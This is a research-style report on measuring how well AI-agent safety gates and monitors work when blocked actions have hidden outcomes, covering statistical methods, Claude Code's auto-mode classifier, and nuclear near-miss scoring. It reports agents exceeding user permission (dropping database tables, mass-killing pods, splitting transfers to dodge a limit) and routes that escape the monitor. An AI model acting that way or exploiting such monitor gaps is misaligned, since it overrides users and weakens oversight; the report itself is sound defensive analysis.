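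Weighting for informative censoring addresses a related problem in trials, where patients who leave early may be sicker than those who stay. The same method can be applied to agent runs that somebody stops partway. The analyst uses the log to estimate the chance that a run with a given history would continue past each check, then weights each surviving run by the inverse of the product of these chances. If reviewers stop half of a certain kind of run at the first check and three quarters of the rest at the second, a run that survives both counts as eight. The calculation is the same as in inverse propensity weighting, except that the probabilities are estimated rather than logged. It can't correct for a kind of run that the gate always stops, because no such runs survive to be weighted. If reviewers act on information outside the log, the weights are wrong and may not help at all.

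### A danger that the inputs do not show

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a November 2026 heart-attack study, shows that models trained only on tested patients can rank untested patients worse than chance. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with catheterisation, an invasive test that few patients undergo. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer trained three models on ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who had the test. The models predicted which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.77. The researchers also checked the scores of untested patients against major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUC was between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

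The two groups have different outcome measures, which could explain a weaker result but hardly a reversed one. The researchers explain the reversal by noting that some forms of the syndrome, such as unstable angina, can leave the ECG normal. When a patient's ECG is normal, doctors order catheterisation mainly because of worrying symptoms or blood tests. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually ill, so the model learns to treat a normal ECG as a bad sign.

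The study's simulation makes the effect easy to calculate. In its most extreme setting for testing, with 70% of cases undetectable from the ECG, a patient with the most normal ECG has an 82% chance of a test if the undetectable disease is present and a 14% chance if it is absent. With the most abnormal ECG, everyone has a 90% chance. These settings imply the following disease rates:

| ECG | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
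|---|---|---|
| Most normal | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested column perfectly would tend to rank untested patients with the disease below those without it. Its AUC among untested patients was 0.378, and weights based on testing probabilities estimated from the ECG alone did not change it. Weights based on the true probabilities, which also reflected the symptoms, raised the AUC to 0.638, as did training without weights on only the detectable form of the disease.

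In real patients, the choice of target mattered in the same way. A model trained to recognise heart attacks caused by a blocked artery predicted later cardiac events in the untested group with an AUC of 0.709. The AUC was 0.310 for a model trained on unstable angina and 0.517 for one trained on all forms together. These three figures are for the same patients and outcome, so they are stronger evidence than the drop between the two groups.

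A monitor could learn a similar mistake from human approvals. Suppose a reviewer approves alarming deletion commands only after confirming that a recent backup exists. Every approved deletion then turns out fine, and a monitor with no information about backups learns that alarming deletions are safer than ordinary commands. The operator could add the backup check to the monitor's inputs, or train the monitor to predict something it can determine from its inputs, such as whether a command deletes production data. A fully automated gate avoids this failure as long as each new monitor receives every input the old one had.

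### Filling in the missing labels

Instead of reweighting the known outcomes, an operator can guess the missing ones and train on the guesses. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, do this with expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting a model to them. They designed it for hospitals that record untested patients as healthy and test some groups less than others. Applied to a gate, it would work as follows:

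1. Train an outcome model m on the allowed actions, and a second model that estimates t, the chance that the gate would allow each action.
2. Label each blocked action with the outcome model's own prediction, Q. Allowed actions keep their real outcomes.
3. Retrain m on all the labels, adding a penalty of −Q · log(1 − m · t) for each blocked action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

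For a blocked action with Q = 50%, one round of retraining lowers the prediction to 35% if actions like it usually run (t = 0.9), and to 49% if they rarely do (t = 0.1). If t = 0, the penalty vanishes and the prediction stays at 50%. Chang and Wiens acknowledge that the method cannot learn where the chance of a label is zero. Under a fixed threshold, every blocked action has zero chance of a label, so the final labels come from the model trained on allowed actions in step 1.

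In tests on synthetic data and a sepsis task, the method reduced performance differences between groups without lowering AUC. The penalty corrects for uneven testing by lowering predictions most where tests are common. It would be awkward in a safety monitor, because it can lower the predicted risk of a blocked action but never raise it.

Expert agreement is another source of labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues fit a model of the experts' decisions and find the cases that experts would let through less than 5% of the time. They treat the experts' implied prediction as the true label for those cases and use ordinary weighting for the disputed ones. This assumes that experts who consistently agree about a kind of case are probably right.

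In a test on records from the Allegheny County child maltreatment hotline, the added labels did not change overall performance, probably because workers were this consistent about only a few of the calls they screened out. The labels helped a great deal in a second test with partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed that test's outcomes so that the confident rejections were correct. They left the problem of misconceptions shared among experts to future work. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), reports that its version of the method did best in every simulated case except the one representing its failure mode.

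A single monitor with a fixed threshold is always consistent, so applying the rule to its log labels every blocked action harmful. Agreement among several monitors would be better evidence, but less so if they were trained on the same data and make the same mistakes.

*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) shows how much the choice of rule matters. It compares nine ways to fill in labels for court cases that a seven-judge Chamber decided but the higher Grand Chamber did not. If five judges found a violation and two did not, one rule labels the case a violation, another labels it 5/7, and a third labels it no violation because at least one judge voted that way. Each rule depends on a different assumption about which judges are right, and nobody can check that assumption without a Grand Chamber decision.

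### Contraction

Contraction, the method that *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced, uses real outcomes instead of guesses. It starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker released and applies a stricter rule to them. Suppose two reviewers each receive a random 1,000 of the actions that a monitor has flagged for human review:

1. Find the more lenient reviewer. Reviewer A allowed 900 actions, of which 18 did harm. Reviewer B allowed 800, of which 12 did harm.
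2. Take A's 900 allowed actions, all of which have known outcomes.
3. Have the new monitor rank them, and block the 100 that it scores highest.
4. Count the harms among the remaining 800. Suppose there are 6.
5. Compare this with B's 12 harms at the same rate of approval.

At that rate, A's decisions combined with the new monitor let through half as many harms as B did.

Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach to compare bail judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, where case assignment appeared to be as good as random. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6% of all defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If the algorithm had chosen the extra defendants to jail, jailing the same number would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%.

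Besides random assignment, the comparison assumes that among people with the same algorithm score, those released by lenient judges are as risky as those released by strict judges. If the lenient judges were better at spotting danger that the file didn't show, the algorithm would get credit for their skill. A's unusual judgment could make a new monitor look better than it is in the same way.

Like a gate's own log, A's record lets us test only stricter rules, so contraction can't evaluate a monitor that would allow any of the 100 actions A blocked. Mathioudakis points out in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* that contraction also needs data from a judge at each level of leniency an analyst wants to compare. His alternative uses the released cases to predict outcomes at any level of leniency, but it works well only if those cases include all kinds of defendant.

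### Several reviewers or gate versions

With stronger assumptions, differences between reviewers can also provide an estimate for the cases that everyone blocks. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of a reviewer as an instrument, a source of variation that affects whether a case gets through but is unrelated to how dangerous it is. With two reviewers, their formula amounts to

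Harm rate = (difference in harms) / (difference in approvals) = (18 − 12) / (900 − 800) = 6%

This implies 60 harmful actions per 1,000. A allowed 18 of them, so the other 42 must be among A's 100 blocks.

The 6% comes from the cases on which the reviewers differ, and the formula applies it to all cases. That is valid only if the gap between the reviewers' chances of approving an action is unrelated to its risk. Reviewers probably disagree most about borderline actions and agree about the worst ones, so the estimate would be too low. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. If we assume only random assignment, the number of harmful actions per 1,000 could be anywhere from 18, if every action A blocked was harmless, to 118, if every one was harmful.

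A limit on how often decision-makers would disagree about the same case can narrow such a range. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses data from panels, where several judges rule on one case, to set such a limit for bail judges. A gate's operator can measure disagreement directly by sending the same blocked actions to several reviewers, without running any of the actions.

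Successive versions of a gate can also serve as a natural experiment. Suppose last month's looser threshold blocked 700 actions in a million and the current one blocks 1,000. The 300 actions that only the current threshold would block ran last month, and 5 of them did harm. If the agent's work hasn't changed, between 5 and 705 of the 1,000 blocked actions are harmful, so recall is at least 33%. If the versions use different monitors, only the outcomes of actions that every version would block stay hidden. Differences between organisations' gates could reveal still more.

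The weak point is that operators tend to change a gate when they deploy a new agent or after an incident, so the actions before and after the change may not be comparable. Running two versions of the gate at once on randomly chosen customers would solve this, but it would no longer be a natural experiment.

### Training against the worst case

An operator who can't determine the missing labels can still train a monitor to do reasonably well whatever they are. Valdrighi and colleagues, whose Proposition 3.1 shows how far ordinary retraining can go wrong, published such a method in October 2026. It gives each hidden label an interval from l to u for the probability that the label is 1. Allowed cases keep their ordinary loss, and for a blocked case the method uses

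ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), with Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses if the label is 1 and if it is 0. The expected loss rises or falls in a straight line with the probability, so the worst value is always at one end of the interval. The formula is a smooth function that lies slightly above that worst value and is easier to minimise.

Suppose the chance that a blocked action is harmful lies between 2% and 30%. Minimizing the exact worst-case loss gives a score of 30%, and the smooth formula gives about 19%. If the interval runs from 0% to 100%, both methods give 50%, which provides no information about whether the action is harmful.

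The method guards against bad predictions rather than harm. For an interval from 60% to 90%, the exact worst-case score is 60%, because a more confident score would be penalized heavily if the true chance were at the low end. An operator who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm might prefer to use 90%.

The width of the intervals depends on a constant L, which limits how much the probability of harm can change per unit of distance between cases. Suppose L is 0.05, and the allowed actions most similar to a blocked action lie at a distance of 2 from it and do harm 1% of the time. The blocked action's chance of harm is then at most 1% + 2 × 5% = 11%. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining this way stays within a fixed distance of the full-label solution if ordinary retraining with full labels would converge. This distance is smaller when the intervals are narrower. In their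 lending simulation, the average interval width for rejected applicants fell to 0.08, and the method ended closer to the full-label solution than any other they tried, including Chang and Wiens's.

Those results assumed the correct L of 0.15, which nobody can learn from accepted cases alone, because the same accepted cases are compatible with different outcomes among the rejected applicants. Estimating L from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants gave 0.287, and the final distance from the full-label solution rose from 0.212 to 0.363. That was still better than the other methods, but it required random acceptances, which this operator doesn't have.

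A lending expert might be able to supply a safe upper limit for L, because repayment changes gradually with credit scores. A limit is harder to set for an agent's commands, because two commands that differ by one character can have very different results. L may then have to be so large that most intervals run from 0% to 100%.

### Finding the breaking point

Sensitivity analysis starts with a conclusion and asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn it. Suppose an operator wants to conclude that the gate blocks at least half of all harmful actions. As before, 5 of the 1,000 actions just below the threshold did harm. The unknown is how much riskier the blocked actions are:

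| Risk of blocked actions, relative to those just below the threshold | Harmful actions among the 1,000 blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 20% |
| Equal | 5 | 33% |
| 2 times | 10 | 50% |
| 10 times | 50 | 83% |
| 20 times (the true value) | 100 | 91% |

The conclusion holds if blocked actions are at least twice as risky as those just below the threshold, and fails otherwise. An operator who reports this minimum ratio lets readers judge the assumption for themselves, which they can't do from a single recall figure.

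*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for cases where unrecorded factors influenced the earlier decisions. It derives bounds on measures such as the true and false positive rates, and shows how to estimate those bounds from data. Kleinberg and colleagues also varied their assumption about what judges saw beyond the file, and report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme versions. This supports their estimates better than the assumption alone would.

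The evidence an operator needs depends on the conclusion. A factor of two may be easy to defend if the monitor has ranked actions well in the past. To conclude that the gate blocks at least 90% of harmful actions, the operator would need a factor of 18. Defending that would take separate evidence about the blocked actions, such as experts' verdicts on what each one would have done.

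## Judging blocked actions and counting near misses

A person or a model can examine each blocked action and judge what it would have done if it had run. This judgment, used in place of the outcome, is a judged label. A perfect judge would sort the 1,000 blocked actions in the running example into 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and the operator would know the gate's precision without letting any of them run. Real judges make mistakes, and they often answer a different question from the one the operator needs answered.

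### Rules, permission and harm

A judge may be deciding whether an action broke a rule, whether the user had authorised it, or whether it would have caused harm. These often coincide, but not always:

| Action | Broke a rule | Unauthorised | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a package that the project already lists, despite a general rule against outside code | Yes | No | No |
| Restarting a service that doesn't exist, in a part of the system the user never mentioned | No | Yes | No |
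| Running a deployment tool, as the user asked, that also overwrites source code | No | No | Yes |

The last row comes from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed. One replaced a source file with a comment, and the other dropped three database tables during a migration. The user had requested exactly these actions, so a judge assessing permission would correctly label both as authorised, and a monitor trained on those labels would learn to allow the commands.

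Only the harm column corresponds to Y(1), the outcome the gate hides. Permission is usually easier to judge than harm, because much of the evidence for permission is in the conversation, while harm depends on the systems the action touches.

### How auto mode decides

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

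Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Tools that only read or search run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through these steps:

1. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and gives a one-word answer. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs.
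2. If it answers "block", it reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user authorised.
3. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the program stops.

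The classifier never receives the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the output of tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

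Auto mode therefore checks for broken rules and missing permission as well as danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

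| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The 52 in the test set came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. There are so few because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to notice and label it. If an employee approved a dangerous action out of habit and nobody spotted it later, it isn't in the set. The test set therefore has selective labels too, because it includes only actions that people noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same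 actions as people, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

A rate of 17% means about 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 30%. At those rates, 10 to 33 of the 110 harmful actions in the running example would get through. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 220 cases, and ±2 points would take about 1,400. The first-stage rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so the published rates may be averages over repeated runs. Repeated runs would reduce the noise in the classifier's answers but wouldn't make the 52 actions more representative.

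In the running example, a gate that missed 17% of harmful actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones would block about 91 harmful actions and 4,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 2%.

### Comparing the classifier with people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%:

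| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence against using routine approvals as labels, which would have marked 910 dangerous commands as safe. It is weaker evidence about people whose main task is reviewing blocked actions, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The main comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

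Anthropic also had a model grade each of a set of real sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Using separate scales avoids confusing permission with harm. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

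These percentages cover only sessions that an automated safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Suppose each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions, all flagged. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Comparing all sessions, flagged or not, would remove the distortion from flagging but not the one from users choosing their mode.

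### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs. The user's aim was always clear, but each request left the exact targets or the level of risk vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to block 81% of those that went beyond the user's permission (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it blocked 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond permission and 22 of the 111 permitted ones.

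Much of the difference from 17% comes from the tasks. Ji and colleagues looked for hard cases, while someone had already judged the 52 actions in Anthropic's set to be wrong. The new test also counted edits to project files, which the classifier never received. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and, calculated from the published rates, 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions that the classifier did check, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

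The two tests also used different labels. Anthropic's set contains dangerous actions, while the benchmark labels actions by whether they exceed permission, which an action can do without looking dangerous. Machine Heart reports a miss rate of 94.4% for requests about a single object and 77.6% for the broadest requests. This suggests that the classifier responds more to how much damage an action could do than to the limits of the user's request.

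In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84, and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

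Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

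When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Much of the high miss rate therefore reflects missing information rather than poor judgment. The misses still matter for safety, because real users also leave limits unstated and deleting a colleague's files does the same damage either way. But if an operator trained a monitor on the benchmark's labels without supplying the limits, the monitor would have to guess which actions were out of scope.

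### Missing context and unstable verdicts

Stating the limits didn't help with every action. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. In a separate comparison of nine models, Yang and colleagues found that judges given the limits but not the tool outputs missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the outputs.

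There are good reasons to restrict what a gate's classifier reads, but a judge labelling blocked actions afterwards can use the full record, including tool outputs. The judge can also look up who owned the job and spend an hour on a difficult case. Planted instructions could still mislead a model acting as the judge, but that would produce a bad label, which another judge can correct, rather than an irreversible action.

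*SudoBench* (2026) shows how missing text affects a judge's labels. A judge model sorted agents' refusals by whether they mentioned a lack of authorisation, and it marked 37% of one group as ambiguous. Most of these labels disappeared when the judge received the full text of each response. A single figure for overall agreement would have hidden how much two judges differed on one label. They agreed on 95.5% of the cases that one of them had attributed to authorisation, but on only 38% of those it had called unrelated.

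The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same action. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Collecting several verdicts on each action would at least show which labels are unstable.

Refusals can make a judge look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, blocks rose from 23 to 134. An operator who collects judged labels should record a refusal as a missing label rather than a finding of harm.

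### Experts' guesses about hidden outcomes

Doctors face a similar problem after a cardiac arrest. If they withdraw life support from a patient who they think won't recover, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether recovery was possible. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients from one centre. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, had hidden the outcome. Three to five experts independently estimated the chance that each of these patients would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

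The experts chose from seven ranges of probability, which Shen and colleagues converted into numbers and averaged. They then trained a model on both kinds of patient:

L = L(known) + λ · average of (f(x) − g)²

L(known) is the loss on patients with known outcomes, f(x) is the model's prediction, g is the experts' average guess, and λ sets how much the guesses count. If the experts' average is 2% and the model predicts 42%, that patient contributes 0.16 to the average.

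The researchers tested the model separately on the two groups. For known outcomes they used AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For hidden outcomes they measured the average distance from the experts' guesses:

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
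| Moderate use of guesses | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of guesses | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The last two models also gave extra weight to patients with known bad outcomes. AUC hardly changes because it measures only how well a model ranks patients, but the predicted probabilities change greatly. On patients whose outcomes were known, the model closest to the experts did worse than a model that gave everyone a 50% chance, which would have a Brier score of 0.25.

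Among patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so a model trained only on those patients gave the rest much better odds of recovery than the experts did. A monitor trained only on allowed actions is likely to underestimate the danger of blocked actions in the same way. Its operator could follow Shen and colleagues and score it separately on allowed actions, using real outcomes, and on blocked actions, using judged labels, because a combined score would almost entirely reflect the allowed actions.

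A model that comes within 5 points of the experts' guesses may still be far from the truth. Shen and colleagues treat those guesses as evidence of what experts believe, not as outcomes. If doctors are generally too pessimistic about some kind of patient, they will withdraw treatment too often, and the experts who review those cases will tend to agree with them.

### Shared blind spots

A judge who makes the same mistakes as the monitor will confirm them. The tester study lets us measure this overlap because all of the planted commands were dangerous. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, or about 15%. They also refused 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed. If those 6 were also 15% of the total, auto mode would have allowed about 41 commands, and 35 would have got past both. In fact, 110 got past both, so an estimate that assumed independent mistakes would have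 left out about two thirds of them.

The overlap could be larger when the judge and the monitor are related models. According to Machine Heart, the stress test by Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to label actions that a Claude Sonnet classifier had checked, and people verified the labels. Yang and colleagues took their labels from reference answers that a program could check. This avoids the risk, but someone has to decide the right answer in advance.

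An operator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose the judge labels a share q of blocked actions harmful, recognises a share a of the truly harmful ones and wrongly condemns a share b of the harmless ones. The true harmful share is then

(q − b) / (a − b)

In the running example, a judge with a = 80% and b = 10% would label 80 harmful actions and 90 harmless ones as harmful, so q is 17%. The formula gives 7% / 70%, or 10%, which is correct. But an operator who believed b was 5% would get 16%, and one who believed it was 15% would get 3%. Because most blocked actions are harmless, a small error in b changes the estimate a lot.

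Measuring a and b requires actions that resemble the blocked ones and have known outcomes. The operator could get some by releasing a few blocked actions at random. The operator could then use the judge's verdicts as the outcome model in the doubly robust estimator, where the released actions correct the judge's bias on average. For actions too dangerous to release, the operator has to use error rates measured on other cases and hope that they apply.

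### Attempts and completed violations

An operator can count attempted violations no matter how strict the gate is. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank. The rules forbade any transfer above $1,000 and any attempt to get around the limit by splitting a payment. One version of the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and another recorded them but let them through. On tasks that needed arithmetic, Llama 3.1, an older open model, attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%.

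Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. This is true of any working gate, but the exact halving may come from how they counted. They ran 50 trials of each kind in each version of the bank, yet report these two rates for 100 trials. If they pooled the two versions, half of the trials were blocked and could not have ended in a completed violation. Forty-one violations in the 50 unblocked trials would be 41% of all trials but 82% of those where a completed violation was possible, so the agent may have completed every violation it attempted when unblocked.

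Counting attempts is an imperfect way to measure danger. Retries inflate the count, so it makes more sense to count whole plans or sessions, as Stripe does with payments. A gate also records only the attempts it recognises. In one trial, the agent split a $2,000 payment into two transfers of $1,000, and a gate that checked only the size of each transfer would have recorded no attempt.

A test provides little evidence of how well the gate works when agents rarely attempt anything harmful. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack three Claude models with planted instructions while auto mode was on, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the gate had almost no harmful actions to block.

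### How nuclear regulators score near misses

A count of attempts gives the same weight to a trivial violation and a narrow escape. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes them through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each reported event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. The NRC created the programme after a 1978 review called for more use of operating data and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strengthened the case for it. The programme is still running, and the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

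The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method, which for an event that shuts down a reactor works roughly as follows:

1. A national laboratory screens the plants' event reports for warning signs such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system. About 85% of reports go no further.
2. For the rest, an analyst takes a risk model of the particular plant, which maps the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage.
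3. The analyst treats the failures that occurred as certain. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing.
4. The model adds up the probability of every remaining path to core damage.

In simplified form, the result is

P(core damage | event) = Σ over paths of Π P(each remaining barrier fails)

where each barrier's probability takes account of the failures before it. The NRC usually calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

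On August 10, 2020, a storm with winds above 100 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Both emergency diesel generators started. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling-water system, and operators bypassed the strainer. They restored outside power to the safety systems about 25 hours after losing it, and the core was not damaged. The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) treats the loss of power and the clogged strainer as certain but allows for the possibility of the generators failing.

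The estimated chance of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a 5% to 95% range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. The likeliest path, about 35% of the total, was a failure of both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems, with no power restored within 30 minutes. The NRC also varied the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.08% |
| One generator twice as likely to fail while running | 0.15% |
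| Operators five times as likely to make errors with portable backup equipment | 0.19% |
| No portable backup equipment | 0.78% |

The storm would add nothing to a simple count of accidents. But by the main estimate, one in 1,250 similar events would cause core damage on average. The regulator can use such estimates to learn about a plant's weaknesses long before an accident.

### What a version for AI agents would need

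Some blocked actions look like good candidates for scoring as precursors. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. To score this session, an analyst would need to know what else might have stopped the damage, and how reliably.

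Suppose a gate blocks a command to delete a production database. The agent's credentials have a 50% chance of permitting the deletion, and the backup has a 5% chance of failing. If the gate had allowed the command, the chance of permanent loss would have been 50% × 5%, or 2.5%. This probability is a judged label, and engineers can check its parts without running the command by inspecting the credentials and practising restoring the backup.

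The whole system's risk also depends on the gate, which might miss a similar command next time. With auto mode's 17% miss rate, each such attempt has about a 0.4% chance of causing permanent loss. Uncertainty from the 52 test cases gives a range of about 0.2% to 0.7%.

The calculation badly understates the risk if the barriers can fail together. If the same credentials give access to the backup, an agent that deletes the database may delete the backup too, and the chance of loss if the gate allows the deletion rises from 2.5% to as much as 50%. The NRC explicitly accounts for such common causes. For the storm, it assumed that 12.6% of strainer blockages would affect both cooling-water systems at once.

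An operator would therefore need what the nuclear industry already has: a rule about which events to report, a map of the barriers in each deployment, and tested failure rates for each barrier. Outside review also matters, because small changes in the assumptions can change the result a lot. At the NRC, a second analyst checks every evaluation, and the plant has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor. The hardest part is probably keeping the failure rates up to date, since an operator can replace an agent's model far more often than a power company replaces a generator.

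Precursor analysis can also miss the path that leads to the real accident. In 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled many safety systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage in that event at 40%, among the highest on its list. Yet most of its standard plant models still don't include fires that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those separately.

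A gate's log has similar gaps. In the stress test of auto mode, the 51 out-of-scope file edits never reached the classifier, so a count of blocked actions would include none of them. If the number of near misses falls, the agent may have become safer, or it may have moved to a route that the gate doesn't check. To look for such routes, an operator can list every way an agent could cause a given kind of damage and check which of them would leave a record.

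## Replaying logs and re-running blocked actions from saved states

A judge has to imagine what a blocked action would have done. If the operator saved a copy of the agent's environment at the moment of the block, engineers can instead restore the copy, run the action there and observe the outcome. This snapshot re-run only shows what happens in the copy, and the outcome also depends on what the agent does next.

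### What an agent does after a block

When the gate blocks an action, the agent responds to the refusal, often by trying again. So far, this report has mostly treated a blocked action as a single record with a missing outcome, which leaves out the agent's response.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) counted repeated calls in tests of a guardrail on five language models. When the guardrail gave no reason for a refusal, one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions. When the guardrail explained what was missing, the total across all five models fell from 983 blocked calls to 719. Agents also met the requirement and completed the call for 9.1% of refused actions, up from 5.5%. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) describes earlier research in which coding agents instead abandoned blocked paths and built alternatives. Two gates with the same threshold can therefore produce different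 agent behaviour if they word their refusals differently.

### Identical logs, different results

Ray proves that logs collected without a gate can't show how well a gate will work. The proof compares two systems in which an agent takes two steps and the monitor gives every action the same score. The first action is harmful with probability q. If the first action runs, the second is always harmless. If a gate blocks the first action, the second is still harmless in system A but harmful with probability p in system B.

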